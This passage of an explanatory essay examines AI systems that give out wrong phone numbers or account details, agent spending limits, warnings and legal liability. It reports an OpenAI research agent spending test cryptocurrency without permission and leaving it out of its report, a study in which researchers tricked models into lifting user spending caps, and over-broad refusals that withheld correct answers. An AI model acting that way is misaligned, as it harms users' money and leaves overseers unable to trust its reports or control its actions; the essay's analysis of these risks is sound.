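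Two recent reports show models ignoring limits on spending. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) describes a research agent at OpenAI that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. This violates both parts of the September 2025 principle that a model should minimize irreversible actions and disclose them. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted their spending caps. A rule such as "ask before paying a new account" also depends on models obeying such limits, though neither report concerns a wrong identifier.

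Written instructions can work very well, as 1Password's security guide did in the company's own test. Explicit stakes worked much less well in the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, so a model given c and L may still fail to apply the decision rule. It seems safer to enforce the limit in ordinary software, for example by blocking any payment to an account the user hasn't confirmed.

### When caution backfires

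If a model withholds a phone number, the user still needs one and will probably search for it. The top result may be an advertisement or page that a fraudster has placed there. In the formula, this is a high q, and it can make a refusal worse than a mediocre answer. This objection to withholding the number is much weaker when the model sends the user to one particular place, such as the back of the card.

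Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* advises people to ignore phone numbers in Google's AI summaries and go to the company's official website, which it describes as one extra click. The advice is good, and the description accurate, for people who already know the website's address. Others have to find the address first, and they then have the same problem verifying it as they had with the phone number.

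Broad refusals also deprive people of correct answers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter probably did when it blocked many of Chen and colleagues' coding requests.

A warning seems to avoid these drawbacks because the user still gets the answer, but whether it helps depends on how it appears. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. When the browser interrupted them with a warning and made them choose, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded a warning that didn't interrupt them.

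*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million browser warnings shown in everyday use. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. So whether people heed a warning depends heavily on its design and subject.

A line of small print under every chatbot answer is much closer to a passive warning than to one that interrupts the user. If 98% of a chatbot's phone numbers are right and all of them carry the same warning, 49 out of 50 warnings are false alarms. A product would do better to interrupt rarely, when the user is about to pay or an agent is about to install something.

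The wording of the answer may also help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. These results may not carry over to identifiers, because people can use what they already know to answer a medical question but can't work out a bank's phone number that way.

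Source labels are limited for a different reason, because few people open them. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. A label that shows the domain can still help users who only glance at it, if they know the company's real domain. If a fraudster planted a phone number, the label leads to the page where it was planted, so opening it may not expose the fraud.

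### Who should be responsible

A common principle in the economics of law is to place responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. With identifiers, that party varies because the parties involved know different things.

The user knows whom they meant to reach and sometimes has a card or old invoice with the right details. But even a careful user can be misled, as Dave Gaudreau was by Meta's own chatbot. Making users responsible for verification also works poorly for agents, because their main selling point is that the user doesn't have to watch them.

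A model's developer can reduce invented identifiers in every product that uses the model, and can train it to express uncertainty. But even a well-trained model can't look up who registered a domain yesterday if it has no tools. Registries, phone companies and search platforms have better ownership records or can spot the same planted number on thousands of pages, but they can't tell what a particular user wanted. GitHub also reasonably argues that creating a repository under an available name is normal behavior.

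The strongest case is for giving the main duty to the product maker, because it decides whether the model searches before answering, which addresses an agent may pay and when a person has to approve. One update to Cursor's coding agent removed most errors about who owned a repository, without a new model. A company that makes the model, the product and the search engine, as Google does, has few others to blame.

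In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A user who lets an agent spend $200 on shoes has accepted a price limit, but not necessarily the agent's opinion about which shop is genuine.

The best-known ruling close to this issue is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterward. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal held that he had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, and awarded him about C$812. The same reasoning would count against a company whose chatbot gave out a wrong support number for it and whose only defense was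 that customers should check. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't address a general chatbot that gives the wrong number for another company.

Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives both a reason to prevent the fraud. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules under which an online platform would owe money to a bank that had refunded a victim, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Neither scheme clearly covers a chatbot that repeats a planted phone number, because the chatbot is not a payment firm and may not count as the platform that hosts the fraudster's text.
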